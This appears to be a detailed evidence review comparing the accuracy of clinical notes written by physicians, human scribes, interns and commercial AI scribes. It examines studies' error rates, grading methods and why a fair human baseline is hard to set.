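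Doctors have a financial reason to leave the surplus text in. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began to tie payment to documentation. *Electronic Health Records* (2019), a commentary on Berdahl's study, lists history, examination and medical decision-making as the key factors in billing for an emergency visit. A note that covered more body systems could support a higher charge. Fear of auditors is another reason to keep the text. Ninety-four percent of compliance officers hold that care without documentation didn't happen, according to the title of the American Medical Association's *94% of compliance officers say*.

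The actor study has the most direct evidence on whether billing incentives affect notes. In 21 visits the note justified a higher billing level than the recording did, and in only 4 a lower one. Forty notes qualified for level 4 billing, while the recordings supported it for 23. Careless mistakes should raise and lower the billing level about equally often, so the imbalance suggests an incentive, although a template that pads every note would produce the same pattern. Berdahl's team chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure made a difference, and the doctors behaved much the same at both.

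Berdahl's data end in 2018, and American billing rules have changed since then. The association's article describes newer coding guidelines that require less documentation for a given level of service, and Medicare's new rules for office visits were due to take effect in 2021. Notes written today may contain less padding, so a clinic shouldn't use these percentages as its own baseline.

### Recorded but not performed

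Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a sprained ankle, never looks in the ears, and signs a note that records a normal ear examination. Some doctors would defend the line as a convention that misleads nobody, because colleagues know it came from a template. In Berdahl's table, the doctors mostly did perform the examinations relevant to the complaint, which gives this defence some support.

But a convention works only if readers know when it applies. The newsletter *How your documented physical exam is putting you at risk* quotes an internist, Adam Rodman: "I have never once trusted a templated exam in my life." Such a reader isn't misled, but he also learns nothing from the examinations that did take place, because they look the same in the notes as those that didn't. Less suspicious readers are worse off. One patient in Bell's survey, who worked in medicine, was alarmed to read of examinations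 that hadn't been done. Another objected that a cardiologist repeatedly wrote that the patient "denied" symptoms he or she had never been asked about. Insurers and courts haven't agreed to the convention either.

The line is a lie if the doctor knew that the examination didn't happen and signed anyway, perhaps because the bill depends on it, but an error if the doctor overlooked a default sentence at the end of a shift. The note looks the same either way, and none of these studies could distinguish the two. Some false entries are deliberate. AHRQ PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011) summarises a survey in which more than half of the physicians admitted to questionable practices, such as recording information they hadn't obtained themselves or writing notes on patients they hadn't seen.

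Intent doesn't matter when comparing human notes with AI notes. A doctor who writes "all other systems negative" without asking makes the same kind of unsupported statement as an AI scribe that adds "no chest pain", and often makes several at once. Graders should count both as errors of commission. If they count the scribe's statement as a hallucination but excuse the doctor's as house style, the comparison will be unfair to the scribe. How much harm each error does is a separate question. For example, recording an ear exam that never happened will usually do very little harm to a patient with a sprained ankle.

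### Clinicians' notes as a standard

These findings rule out using the clinician's note as the reference standard. Suppose a doctor examines five body systems and says so aloud, but the note's template lists eight. If graders checked AI scribes against that note, a scribe that reported the five would be marked down for three omissions, while one that invented the other three would get full marks. Even without a template, clinicians write things that the transcript doesn't support. In *FactsR* (2025), an evaluation of a commercial documentation system, clinicians' notes served as the standard and so scored a perfect 1.0 for completeness. They also scored lowest of all the notes tested for groundedness, or support in the transcript, at 0.922. The developers attribute this to clinicians condensing and abstracting what they hear, which a good note often requires.

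The same notes are still a legitimate human baseline, but the standard they set varies widely between kinds of entry. By Berdahl's figures, 47% of the verifiable examination entries had no support, so an AI scribe could invent four in ten of its own examination entries and still be "no worse" than the emergency doctors. Nobody would accept that from a machine, and the comparison doesn't oblige anyone to. For an abdominal examination in a patient with abdominal pain, the doctors' rate was 5%, a far more demanding standard and the one that matters to the patient. A clinic that measures its own notes before buying should therefore assess the review of systems and the examination separately from the history, diagnosis and plan, and should separate entries that bear on the complaint from the rest. If everything were pooled into one error rate, the doctors' unsupported routine entries would raise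 the baseline, and the software could pass while making more mistakes in the parts of the note that doctors mostly get right.

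## How accurate human scribes are

A clinic that employs human scribes has a different baseline, and researchers know even less about it. Woodcock and Bergstrom (2019), in *Medical Scribes and Patient Safety*, found only three studies that evaluated scribes' notes. The occupation was already large by then. Pranaat and colleagues cite a count of about 10,000 American scribes in 2014 and a projection of 20,000 by 2016.

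### Who scribes are and how they learn the job

Many scribes are students who hope to become doctors or nurses. Others are medical assistants or nurses who write notes alongside their clinical duties. Some work for the hospital and some for a staffing agency. American scribes need no certificate, and *The future of medical scribes documenting in the electronic health record* (Corby, Whittaker and colleagues, 2021) still described the profession as unregulated. A survey of 355 physicians, summarised in Healthcare Innovation's *Drilling Down into Important Issues Around the Use of Medical Scribes*, found that 44% of scribes had no prior experience and only 22% had any certification.

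According to the same survey, the doctor trains the scribe in 55% of cases. Pranaat's team finds this paradoxical, since many doctors hire a scribe because they feel poorly trained on the record software themselves. The Joint Commission's 2018 guidance requires employers to train scribes in medical terminology, privacy law, billing and the record system, but the amount of training can vary with the scribe's background.

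The amount of training scribes receive varies widely, even among programmes that researchers have studied. *Medical scribes* (Misra-Hebert, Amah and colleagues, 2016) describes medical assistants who became scribes after two two-hour sessions and half a day of observed clinic work. In *Impact of a medical scribe on clinical efficiency and quality* (Pozdnyakova Piersa, Laiteerapong and colleagues, 2021), an agency gave its scribe 40 hours of training in medical terminology and four hours on the clinic's software. The student scribes in *Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors' productivity and patient throughput* (Walker, Ben-Meir and colleagues, 2019) took a course of 30 to 40 hours, spent two days in a classroom and then worked under a doctor who tested them every shift. The quickest passed after 3 shifts and the slowest after 16.

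### Five scribes and one expert's note

Pranaat and colleagues tested scribes in a simulation at Oregon Health & Science University. They recruited five of the eight scribes in a women's health clinic, all with at least a year of scribing experience and six months in that clinic. Each scribe sat in an examination room, read a simulated patient's chart, watched a film of an obstetrics and gynaecology visit and wrote the note in a copy of the hospital's record system. The three filmed visits lasted between 6 and 18 minutes. The researchers also prepared an expert's note for each visit from its script, then broke every note into data elements, meaning single facts such as a symptom the patient had or lacked.

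The five scribes watched the same films but wrote very different notes. Only 17% of the elements they recorded appeared in all five notes for a visit, and 26% appeared in just one. For the third visit, the shortest note had 94 words and the longest had 302.

According to the paper's text, individual scribes captured between 50% and 76% of the elements in the expert's notes. Between 38% and 81% of the elements that the scribes wrote down were also in the expert's notes. The paper's own counts suggest that it has these two ranges the wrong way round. These are the counts for the history in the first visit, with the percentages that follow from them:

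| Scribe | In both notes | Only in the expert's | Only in the scribe's | Share of the expert's elements captured | Share of the scribe's elements that the expert also had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 34 | 6 | 32% | 73% |
| 2 | 34 | 16 | 11 | 68% | 76% |
| 3 | 31 | 19 | 13 | 62% | 70% |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 10 | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 3 | 20% | 77% |

The first two columns of counts add up to 50 for every scribe, which is consistent with the expert's history having 50 elements. But the paper reports the first scribe's 32% as the share of her own elements that the expert also had, and her 73% as the share of the expert's elements that she captured. If the counts are right, the scribes captured 38% to 81% of the expert's elements, and 50% to 76% of what they wrote was in the expert's notes. Other parts of the paper's table are less consistent, so this correction is only probable. Under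 either reading, no scribe scored above 81% on either measure.

In this history, the scribes differed mainly in how much they left out. About three-quarters of what each scribe wrote matched the expert's note, whether that was 13 elements or 45. They differed even more on the examination from the same visit, where one scribe captured 15 of the expert's 16 elements and another captured none.

The elements found only in a scribe's note are harder to interpret. Pranaat's team counted them all as errors, although some may be true details that the expert chose to leave out, such as a sister's high blood pressure in pregnancy. The scribes had also read the patient's chart, so they could have added true facts that nobody mentioned in the film. Finding out which extra elements were false would require checking each one against the film and the chart. The share of extra elements is therefore closer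 to an upper limit on false statements than to an estimate of them.

Some of the extra details were certainly false. Two of the five scribes recorded examination findings for the third visit that were not in the film. The emergency doctors in Berdahl's study also recorded examination findings that had no basis in the visit, whether or not they had a scribe.

The test was also harder than ordinary work in some respects. A scribe can't ask a doctor on film to repeat a dose. No doctor reviewed the notes afterwards, so the results describe draft notes only. Five people from one clinic are far too few to support an error rate for the whole occupation.

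### Interns writing for surgeons

A much larger study followed junior doctors who wrote the notes while a senior surgeon led the ward round. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 bedside encounters with 78 patients at two Australian hospitals and compared the transcripts with the notes in the patients' records. They divided each conversation into discussion points, and a clinician with more than 20 years of experience graded every point by importance. Major points, such as booking an operation or changing a patient's diet, were those whose omission would probably affect the patient's progress directly or seriously, or delay discharge. Minor points were relevant, but omitting them would do little or no harm.

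| Discussion points | Recorded correctly | Recorded incorrectly | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (1,230) | 67.6% | 4.1% | 28.3% |
| Minor (545) | 55.0% | 4.4% | 40.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that interns omitted 32.4% of major information, but that figure includes the 4.1% they recorded incorrectly. Interns were less likely to omit major points than minor ones, so they had some sense of what mattered, but they were about equally likely to record either kind incorrectly.

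Some of those entries could have caused harm. One surgeon wanted a urinary catheter removed because of the infection risk, but the written plan was to keep it in. Another patient said "I still feel nauseous", and the note read "denies nausea or vomiting". Eleven percent of the patients had at least one plan recorded incorrectly. But a few of the apparent mistakes may have been corrections. In one encounter, the team heard that a stomach tube had drained 100 mL, and the intern wrote 600 mL. The intern may have checked the fluid chart and written down a more accurate number.

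Individual interns recorded between 35.5% and 88.9% of major points correctly. Chance probably widened that range, because the median intern wrote up only seven encounters, which would contain about 64 major points, and some wrote up fewer. But accuracy was still clearly statistically associated with which intern wrote the note after the team allowed for the patient's age, the hospital and the surgeon. Interns late in their first year did no better than those who had just started. Everybody knew about the camera, so unobserved notes may well be worse.

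Treloar's team calls these interns scribes, and they do the same task as professional scribes, but they differ in ways that could make them more or less accurate. An intern has a medical degree and can recognise the name of a drug or see why a drain matters, but can also use that knowledge to judge a remark unimportant and leave it out, where a student scribe might write it down. Interns have other duties besides writing, and in Australia they usually change specialty about every ten weeks, so they keep having to learn a new team's habits. A professional scribe's main job is to write, and they may work with the same doctor for months. American rules require the doctor to authenticate a scribe's note, while the surgeons on these rounds mostly assumed that the intern had written down what they said.

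### Studies that rate notes or count incidents

Other research is more favorable to scribes but tests accuracy less directly. Misra-Hebert and colleagues compared 108 notes that 18 primary care doctors had written alone with 109 from the months after medical assistants began scribing for them. The notes with a scribe averaged 30.3 out of 45 on the PDQI-9, and the doctors' own notes averaged 28.9. The largest gain was in thoroughness, and the whole difference came from diabetes visits. The two sets scored almost the same on the accuracy item, at 3.11 and 3.05 out of 5. The rater had no recording to check against and knew which notes a scribe had helped to write.

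Pozdnyakova Piersa and colleagues did not tell their raters which notes involved a scribe. They compared 75 notes from before a scribe started with 75 from visits the scribe attended, and both sets averaged 15.6 out of 22. The scribe's notes more often had a clear history of the current illness (92% against 69%). But these were notes the doctors had signed, and the doctors had asked the scribe to spend less time on the assessment and plan because they liked to write those parts themselves. The study also had only one scribe, so its result could reflect that person's skill as much as the value of scribes in general.

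Healio's *Artificial intelligence as good as other methods for documenting hand surgery cases* (2023) describes a study that gave letter grades to 30 notes written by scribes and to notes made in other ways. The study found no significant difference in quality, but with so few notes it could have missed a fairly large one.

Walker and colleagues counted safety incidents instead. Their 12 scribes rotated through five Australian emergency departments. The scribes and doctors reported 16 incidents involving a scribe among 5,098 patients, or about one in 300 consultations. In half of them, the scribe helped prevent an error, for example by noticing that a porter was taking the wrong patient for a scan. One incident concerned the text of a note. A scribe couldn't hear most of a consultation over a nebuliser, a machine that turns medicine into a mist, and documented it incorrectly. The doctor corrected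 the note on review.

The one in 300 figure comes from voluntary reports, which the researchers expect missed most incidents, so it is not an error rate for notes. A scribe who doesn't hear a symptom can't report leaving it out. For *Safe use of the EHR by medical scribes*, Ash, Corby and Mohan (2021) interviewed and observed people working with scribes. Their participants saw no significant risk to patients, which is reassuring about serious events but is weak evidence about omissions that nobody noticed.

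Remote scribes, who listen in from elsewhere or work from a recording, need to be tested separately because a scribe with only an audio connection misses silent examinations, just as an AI scribe does. *Virtual Scribes and Physician Time Spent on Electronic Health Records* compares remote scribes who work during the visit with those who write afterwards. With either kind, doctors spent less time in the record, and their share of the note's text fell by about 30 to 40 percentage points. The study did not measure accuracy. When doctors write less of the note, its accuracy depends more on the scribe and on how carefully the doctor reads the draft.

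### Which scribe is the baseline

In the Oregon counts, the five scribes captured an average of 23 of the 50 elements in the first patient's history. An AI scribe that captured 25 would beat that average and three of the five scribes. A clinic that replaced the second scribe with it would lose 9 elements per history, while one that replaced the fifth would gain 15. Both clinics could truthfully say that the AI scribe had outperformed the average human scribe.

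Job titles and years of service are a poor guide to how accurate a clinic's scribes are. All five Oregon scribes were experienced, and experience made no measurable difference among the Australian interns. Woodcock and Bergstrom, one of whom managed the Oregon scribe programme, say that scribes are rarely interchangeable and that replacing one with another often takes significant retraining. Student scribes also leave for medical school, so even a careful measurement of a clinic's scribes can be out of date within a couple of years.

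The doctor's part in the note also varies. In *Medical scribes have a variable impact on documentation workflows* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2022), every doctor who worked with a scribe went back to edit records later in the day, but what the scribes wrote and how the doctors used it differed widely. A signed note therefore reflects the work of a particular scribe and doctor, and a scribe can look more accurate than they are if the doctor corrects their mistakes.

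A human scribe baseline is usable only if it specifies which scribes were measured, on what kinds of visit, and whether before or after a doctor's review. Human scribes have no general error rate for an AI product to match. Morey and colleagues compared AI with human scribes at the Mayo Clinic, but their result applies to that hospital's scribes, and a hospital with weaker or stronger ones could get the opposite result.

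The practical approach for a clinic deciding whether to replace its scribes is to have several of them and the software write up the same recorded visits, and to report each scribe's result as well as the average. The clinic could aim to match the best scribe's notes through training or hiring. The weakest scribe's notes show where the software is most likely to help, but they shouldn't set the standard for the other scribes' patients.

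## Error rates reported for AI scribes

Comparing AI notes with a human baseline also requires an error rate for the AI notes. Several teams have measured one on draft notes, but they didn't collect human notes of the same visits. Their results therefore can't show whether AI notes are better or worse than human ones, but they do show which mistakes the software makes and how much the error count depends on who checks the notes.

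### Simulated visits

Anderson and colleagues tested four commercial AI scribes and one free one on recordings of 14 simulated outpatient visits, which their university had made to train human scribes. They played each recording from a laptop in a quiet room, with a phone about a foot away running one AI scribe at a time. They then graded the draft notes against their lists of key elements.

| Product | Key elements missing or wrong | Omitted | False | Partly correct | Errors per visit that could cause moderate-to-severe harm |
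|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (commercial) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| B (commercial) | 23.2% | 17.9% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 1.9 |
| C (commercial) | 22.1% | 17.3% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 1.4 |
| D (commercial) | 23.3% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| E (free) | 46.1% | 34.1% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 6.2 |

The headline error rate, 26.3%, is the average for all five AI scribes. The free product raises it considerably, and the four commercial ones average about 21%. Omissions made up roughly three-quarters of the errors.

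Two clinicians rated the harm each error could do if it stayed in the note. Across the five products, about 3 errors per visit could have caused moderate-to-severe harm, or 2.2 without the free product. The worst error came from the free product, in a case of pneumonia with sepsis. The doctor had said the patient needed immediate admission and a specific antibiotic. According to the note, admission would be considered, and antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. The commercial products also made dangerous errors. Product B, like the free product, left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

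Only 35.8% of key elements were correct in all five products' notes, and only 4.3% were missing or wrong in all five. The other 60% were correct in some products' notes but not in others, so a doctor who has learned what one product tends to miss may have to relearn this after switching to another. The human scribes in the Oregon simulation also disagreed with one another about most facts.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, found far fewer errors. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A medical resident read the doctor's part and a researcher read the patient's while one of two commercial products drafted a note. Each product processed every script twice, with different residents, which produced 44 drafts. The residents found 127 errors, or 2.9 per note, and 13 drafts had none.

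The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but the mix of errors differed. Omissions were 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. A quarter of the second product's errors were accurate remarks that were irrelevant or in the wrong place.

Anderson's drafts averaged 16.4 errors per visit, more than five times as many. Much of the difference probably comes from the studies' methods. Anderson's figures imply about 60 key elements per visit, and a grader who checks 60 facts one by one will notice every omission. The residents had no such list and reported what they noticed. A senior physician had also edited their scripts for clarity, which probably made the software's task easier.

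### From transcript to note

Anderson's team also compared the commercial products' transcripts with professional ones. Leaving out slips that couldn't affect the note, it found an average of 13.9 errors per visit, of which 19.5%, or about three per visit, did affect the note. The notes contained several times that many errors, so most of the notes' errors must have arisen when the language model wrote the note. Product C's transcripts had 20.9 errors per visit and product B's had 6.3, yet product C's notes were slightly more accurate.

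The model leaves some misheard words out of the note and can correct others from context. Drug names are harder to correct this way. Medication errors were the most common kind in Anderson's notes, and many seemed to start with a misheard drug name.

Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found a similarly loose link between the quality of transcripts and the quality of notes. They tested six products on four recorded family medicine visits. Two products wrote excellent notes from transcripts that were only good, and another had excellent transcripts but only good notes. A few products lost detail by simplifying medical terms, and in one case a Colles fracture (a type of broken wrist) became a "dog fracture".

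Accents affect transcripts more clearly than notes, perhaps because the language model corrects transcription errors. *Accents Still Confuse AI* reports that two versions of the speech recognition program Whisper made significantly more errors with non-native English speakers, and that running the transcripts through the language model GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy. In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) tested a complete AI scribe by changing the accents in a consultation while keeping the words the same. Errors did not differ significantly with the patient's accent (p = 0.851) or the doctor's (p = 0.98), although omissions were slightly more common when the doctor had a Chinese or Indian accent.

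That result is reassuring but limited. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* covers 70 consultations run through a single product between January and September 2025, and most of the accents were synthetic voices chosen to be intelligible. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians named accents and unclear audio among their reasons for correcting real drafts. TechTarget reports that AI tools in another study were less consistent than human clinicians when visits involved background noise, face masks or non-native speakers.

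Speech impairments had a clearer effect in Draper's test. Recognition was nearly perfect for speakers with a cleft palate but fell sharply for those with phonological impairment, a disorder of speech sound patterns. The recordings weren't medical conversations, so the team could test only the transcripts, not clinical notes. But a language model can't reliably restore a symptom that is missing entirely from the transcript.

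Other voices caused more trouble than ordinary noise. All six products in Ha's test ignored typing and rustling paper. One product put material from an interruption into the note, and two had trouble telling three speakers apart and attributed a third person's statements to the patient. Clinicians in the interviews described the same problem in practice. One draft gave a spouse's transplant history to the patient, and another included a chemotherapy order for someone else, which a nurse had come in to discuss.

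An AI scribe can faithfully record an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on Spanish and English scenarios that contained 20 scripted interpreter mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. Of the 10 mistakes in which the interpreter misreported the patient's words, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. A grader who checked those notes against only the English half of the conversation would have marked them as correct.

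### Physicians rating their own drafts

Taylor and colleagues studied real visits instead. Over two months, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of these, hallucinations in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. They also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had at least one error scored 4 or 5, and 2.5% had a hallucination that severe. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which wasn't the physician's plan.

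The 18% is a share of notes, and it is low compared with the simulation results. The commercial products in Anderson's test omitted about 17% of key elements, and at that rate nearly every draft should have had at least one omission.

This is partly because the question was whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included. Recordings made by actors posing as patients showed that physicians leave out a great deal themselves, so a draft can omit many facts and still pass.

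Memory probably accounts for some of the rest. Biro and colleagues point out that readers can recognise a false statement on the page, but to notice an omission they have to recall what is missing. A quarter of Taylor's ratings came more than 21 hours after the visit, whereas a researcher with a recording can replay it. Self-audits may therefore make omissions look rarer than they are. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who checked a random selection of their own notes also described omissions and hallucinations as infrequent.

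But the higher count may overstate errors, because a physician may have good reason to leave out a fact on a researcher's list. The physician's rating is better evidence of whether a draft contains what that physician wanted, while a recording and an independent grader are better for judging whether it omits something another clinician will need.

Taylor's team also had editing data from the vendor for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Such figures are an unreliable measure of accuracy, though hospitals may be tempted to use them because the software collects them automatically. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data, yet gave full marks to all 26 drafts they rated, so much of their editing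 was presumably a matter of style or preference. A physician who leaves a note unedited may have read it and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all.

### Products tested in 2026

Most of these results come from old software. Taylor's pilot ran in July and August 2024, Biro's team submitted its paper on 1 August 2024, and Anderson's team ran its tests between December 2024 and February 2025. Language models have improved greatly since then.

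Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial products in June and August 2026. They sell evaluation tools but didn't test any product of their own. They ran 142 consultations through the products, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were a mixture of British recordings with actors as patients, simulated American visits and scenarios the researchers wrote themselves.

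An AI model searched every note 12 times and proposed 5,898 errors it rated important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 errors, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes. Several searches could find the same mistake, so the team estimates that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors. A physician on the team checked 21 of them without knowing the models' verdicts and upheld 20, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

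The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One note halved a dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Products also invented details to fill gaps. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Notes of ten telephone consultations recorded physical examinations that never happened, an error the emergency doctors in Berdahl's study also made.

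Some of these errors would be rarer in a clinic, where patient records normally supply a name and sex. Fox's team gave the products no patient records. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

The team then tested how much the result depended on how strictly the errors were reviewed. It took 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, and had the same AI model review them under two instructions. The model upheld 9.3% when told to reject any error it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable. The share of the 115 notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Under the strict instruction, the other company's model found errors in 54.8% of the notes.

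The clinicians' checks suggest that the strict instruction misses real errors. The 46 items they reviewed included 13 proposed errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items, so they may have been inclined to agree with any flagged item.

### Why the rates differ

| Evaluation | Products and test date | How the graders found errors | Result |
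|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 2, by August 2024 | Residents read the draft after acting out the visit | 2.9 errors per note |
| Taylor and colleagues | 1, July–August 2024 | Physicians relied on memory of their own visits | Omissions in 18% of notes |
| Anderson and colleagues | 5, December 2024–February 2025 | Graders used a list of key elements | 26.3% of elements missing or wrong |
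| Fox and colleagues | 3, June and August 2026 | AI models used the transcript | At least one error in 31.3% of notes |

Part of the variation comes from differences between products. Anderson's test used the same visits and grading method for every product, and the worst had nearly three times the error rate of the best. An earlier British comparison by Draper and colleagues also found large differences between products.

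Error rates also depend on the equipment and the task. Menz and colleagues gave an AI scribe video as well as sound and had it record medication histories, a narrower job than writing a whole note. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or 2%. Of these errors, 36 were commissions and 10 were omissions, although omissions are usually more common.

The same model can give different results on the same visit. Anderson and colleagues cite their group's earlier test, in which ChatGPT wrote three notes from each transcript and got only 53% of the key elements right in all three. If a test generates only one note per visit, evaluators can't separate a product's usual performance from luck.

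Graders' strictness affects the mix of errors they report as well as the total. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in the older evaluations that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but only 23.1% in their own. They don't conclude that newer software omits less. Their panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because a reviewer can check a fabrication against the transcript but can nearly always argue that a missing fact didn't matter. The panel also accepted a fact that appeared anywhere in the note. When the team re-examined 40 rejected omissions, they found the fact in another section in 10 of them. A grader who expects allergies in the allergy list would count one recorded elsewhere as missing.

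Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-linked evaluation that found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes. If hallucinations fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one, so this result may be worse than the 11.5% of notes in Taylor's pilot.

These differences make it risky to compare an AI error rate from one study with a human rate from another. Saul Weiner's team found at least one error in 90% of physicians' notes. The software looks about three times as good as the physicians if we compare that figure with the 31.3% in Fox's main count, but slightly worse if we use the 96.5% that Fox's lenient reviewer found. Neither comparison is sound, because nobody has graded the physicians' notes using either of Fox's instructions.

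## AI and human notes of the same encounter

The second premise of the argument from human error is that the error rates of AI and human notes measure the same thing. Rates from separate studies usually don't, because they depend heavily on how strict the grader is, as Fox and colleagues showed. The remedy is to have the same graders judge both kinds of note, ideally for the same visits. Several teams have done this, but they disagree about which notes are better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they obtained the human notes and what material they gave the software.

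### Eleven products and 18 clinicians

Reddy and colleagues published the broadest comparison of products in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, as part of a "technology sprint" sponsored by the US Veterans Health Administration. According to Federal Practitioner, trained actors played the patients in five recorded primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and three people wrote notes for each visit. Six blinded raters scored every note on the 50-point version of the PDQI-9. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the human writers were 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers.

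Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a repost of a news report, has the scores for all five visits:

| Visit | Sound | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Substantial background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | No noise, masks or accents reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
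| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient with diabetes | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last two were not.

More than half of the total gap comes from the back pain visit. Over all five visits, the human notes averaged 41.2 and the AI notes 32.6. Without the back pain visit, the averages are 40.5 and 35.7. In *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026), epocrates tells doctors that AI notes scored lower "by as much as 23 points", which is true only of the back pain visit, where the recording was noisy. The result matters because real clinics can be noisy too, but a clinician would probably notice and discard a draft that earns about 2 out of 5 on each item.

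Poor sound doesn't explain the whole gap. NEJM Clinician lists two visits with accents, one with noise and one with masks, which leaves the heart failure visit with clear sound. The AI notes scored 5.6 points lower there, a larger gap than in either visit with accents. There are too few visits to separate the effect of the sound from that of the medical content.

AI notes scored lower on all ten items. HealthDay (2026) gives the largest gaps as 1.23 points out of 5 for thoroughness, 1.06 for organisation and 1.03 for usefulness. The gaps for freedom from hallucination (0.9) and freedom from bias (0.7) were smaller. The noisy back pain visit can't account for the whole thoroughness gap. Even if its notes differed by 4 points, the most the scale allows, the other four visits would still average a gap of about half a point, assuming that all five counted equally.

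This was a demanding test for the software because the clinicians worked from a recording with no patient waiting, and nobody edited the AI drafts. The researchers acknowledged that the human writers weren't working under clinic conditions, and that professional scribes, who didn't take part, might have scored even higher. The study is good evidence that people can write better notes than these products from the same recording, but it doesn't show whether the notes a tired doctor writes in the evening are also better than the AI's.

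Contracts with the vendors also prevented the team from interpreting results for individual products. This seriously limits the study's use to a buyer, because the products in Anderson's test differed widely, and an average of 32.6 could include one or two products that matched the clinicians. The software is also older than the publication date suggests. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* gives a reference number for the paper, which indicates that the journal received it in 2025, before Fox's team ran its tests.

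In a commentary published with the study, Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group wrote that the findings may give people adopting AI scribes some pause. They argued that note quality has to be balanced against relief from burnout and paperwork. They asked researchers to study real-world performance, decide which qualities of a note matter most, and include patients' views. Their group is part of Kaiser Permanente, so they have experience with AI scribes but also work for an organisation committed to them.

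The request for priorities is well founded, because a PDQI-9 total counts a point lost for wordiness the same as a point lost for hallucination. Reducing clinician burnout might justify accepting somewhat worse notes, but a clinic that relies on this argument can no longer claim that its AI notes are no worse than human ones.

### A vendor's comparison

Palm and colleagues used a similar method and found almost no gap. All five authors list an affiliation with Suki, the company whose AI scribe they tested. They took 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties from the company's October 2024 database. One physician in each specialty wrote the comparison notes, which the paper calls "Gold" notes, from the same recordings and automatic transcripts that the software used. Two other clinicians in that specialty then rated both notes for each visit, with access to the recording and transcript.

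| Measure | Physicians' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Notes with a hallucination | 20% | 31% |
| Share of ratings that preferred this note | 39% | 47% |

The difference in average score would be half a point on Reddy's 50-point scale, compared with nearly 5 points in Reddy's four quieter visits. Palm's raters found the physicians' notes more accurate, succinct and consistent, but the AI notes more thorough and better organised. Reddy's AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness and organisation.

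The choice of recordings probably explains part of this reversal. Reddy's set included heavy noise and masks, while Palm's team excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, visits that weren't in English, and visits that contained details identifying the patient. Only 126 of the 930 visits it screened qualified. Excluding visits to protect privacy was reasonable, but those that remained may have been simpler than usual. Palm's team also tested a single product, whereas Reddy's figures are averages across 11.

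The human baseline was also narrow, because only five people wrote all the Gold notes. Raters tended to favour the physician's notes in paediatrics and in obstetrics and gynaecology, and the AI notes in general medicine, orthopaedics and cardiology. With one writer per specialty, these differences could reflect either the specialty or the writer. The paper acknowledges this problem and says it was particularly pronounced in obstetrics and gynaecology. A difference of 0.05 points could easily reverse if five other physicians had written the notes.

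Raters knew the two sources only as "Model 1" and "Model 2". The paper's figure captions use Model 1 for the AI scribe and Model 2 for the physicians. If raters saw the same labels on every pair, they could have learned to recognise each writer's style and started to favour one overall.

Doctors' preferences between AI notes and their own are also weak evidence about safety. *AI-Assisted Documentation in Emergency Medicine* (Ziccarello and Peterson, 2026) summarises a simulation by Lipinski and colleagues in which 63% of the 16 emergency doctors preferred the AI note to the one they had dictated, even though they found hallucinations in one and a half times as many AI notes as dictated ones. Saving work may be part of the reason, since the doctors took an average of 1 minute 15 seconds to edit an AI note and 2 minutes 5 seconds to dictate their own.

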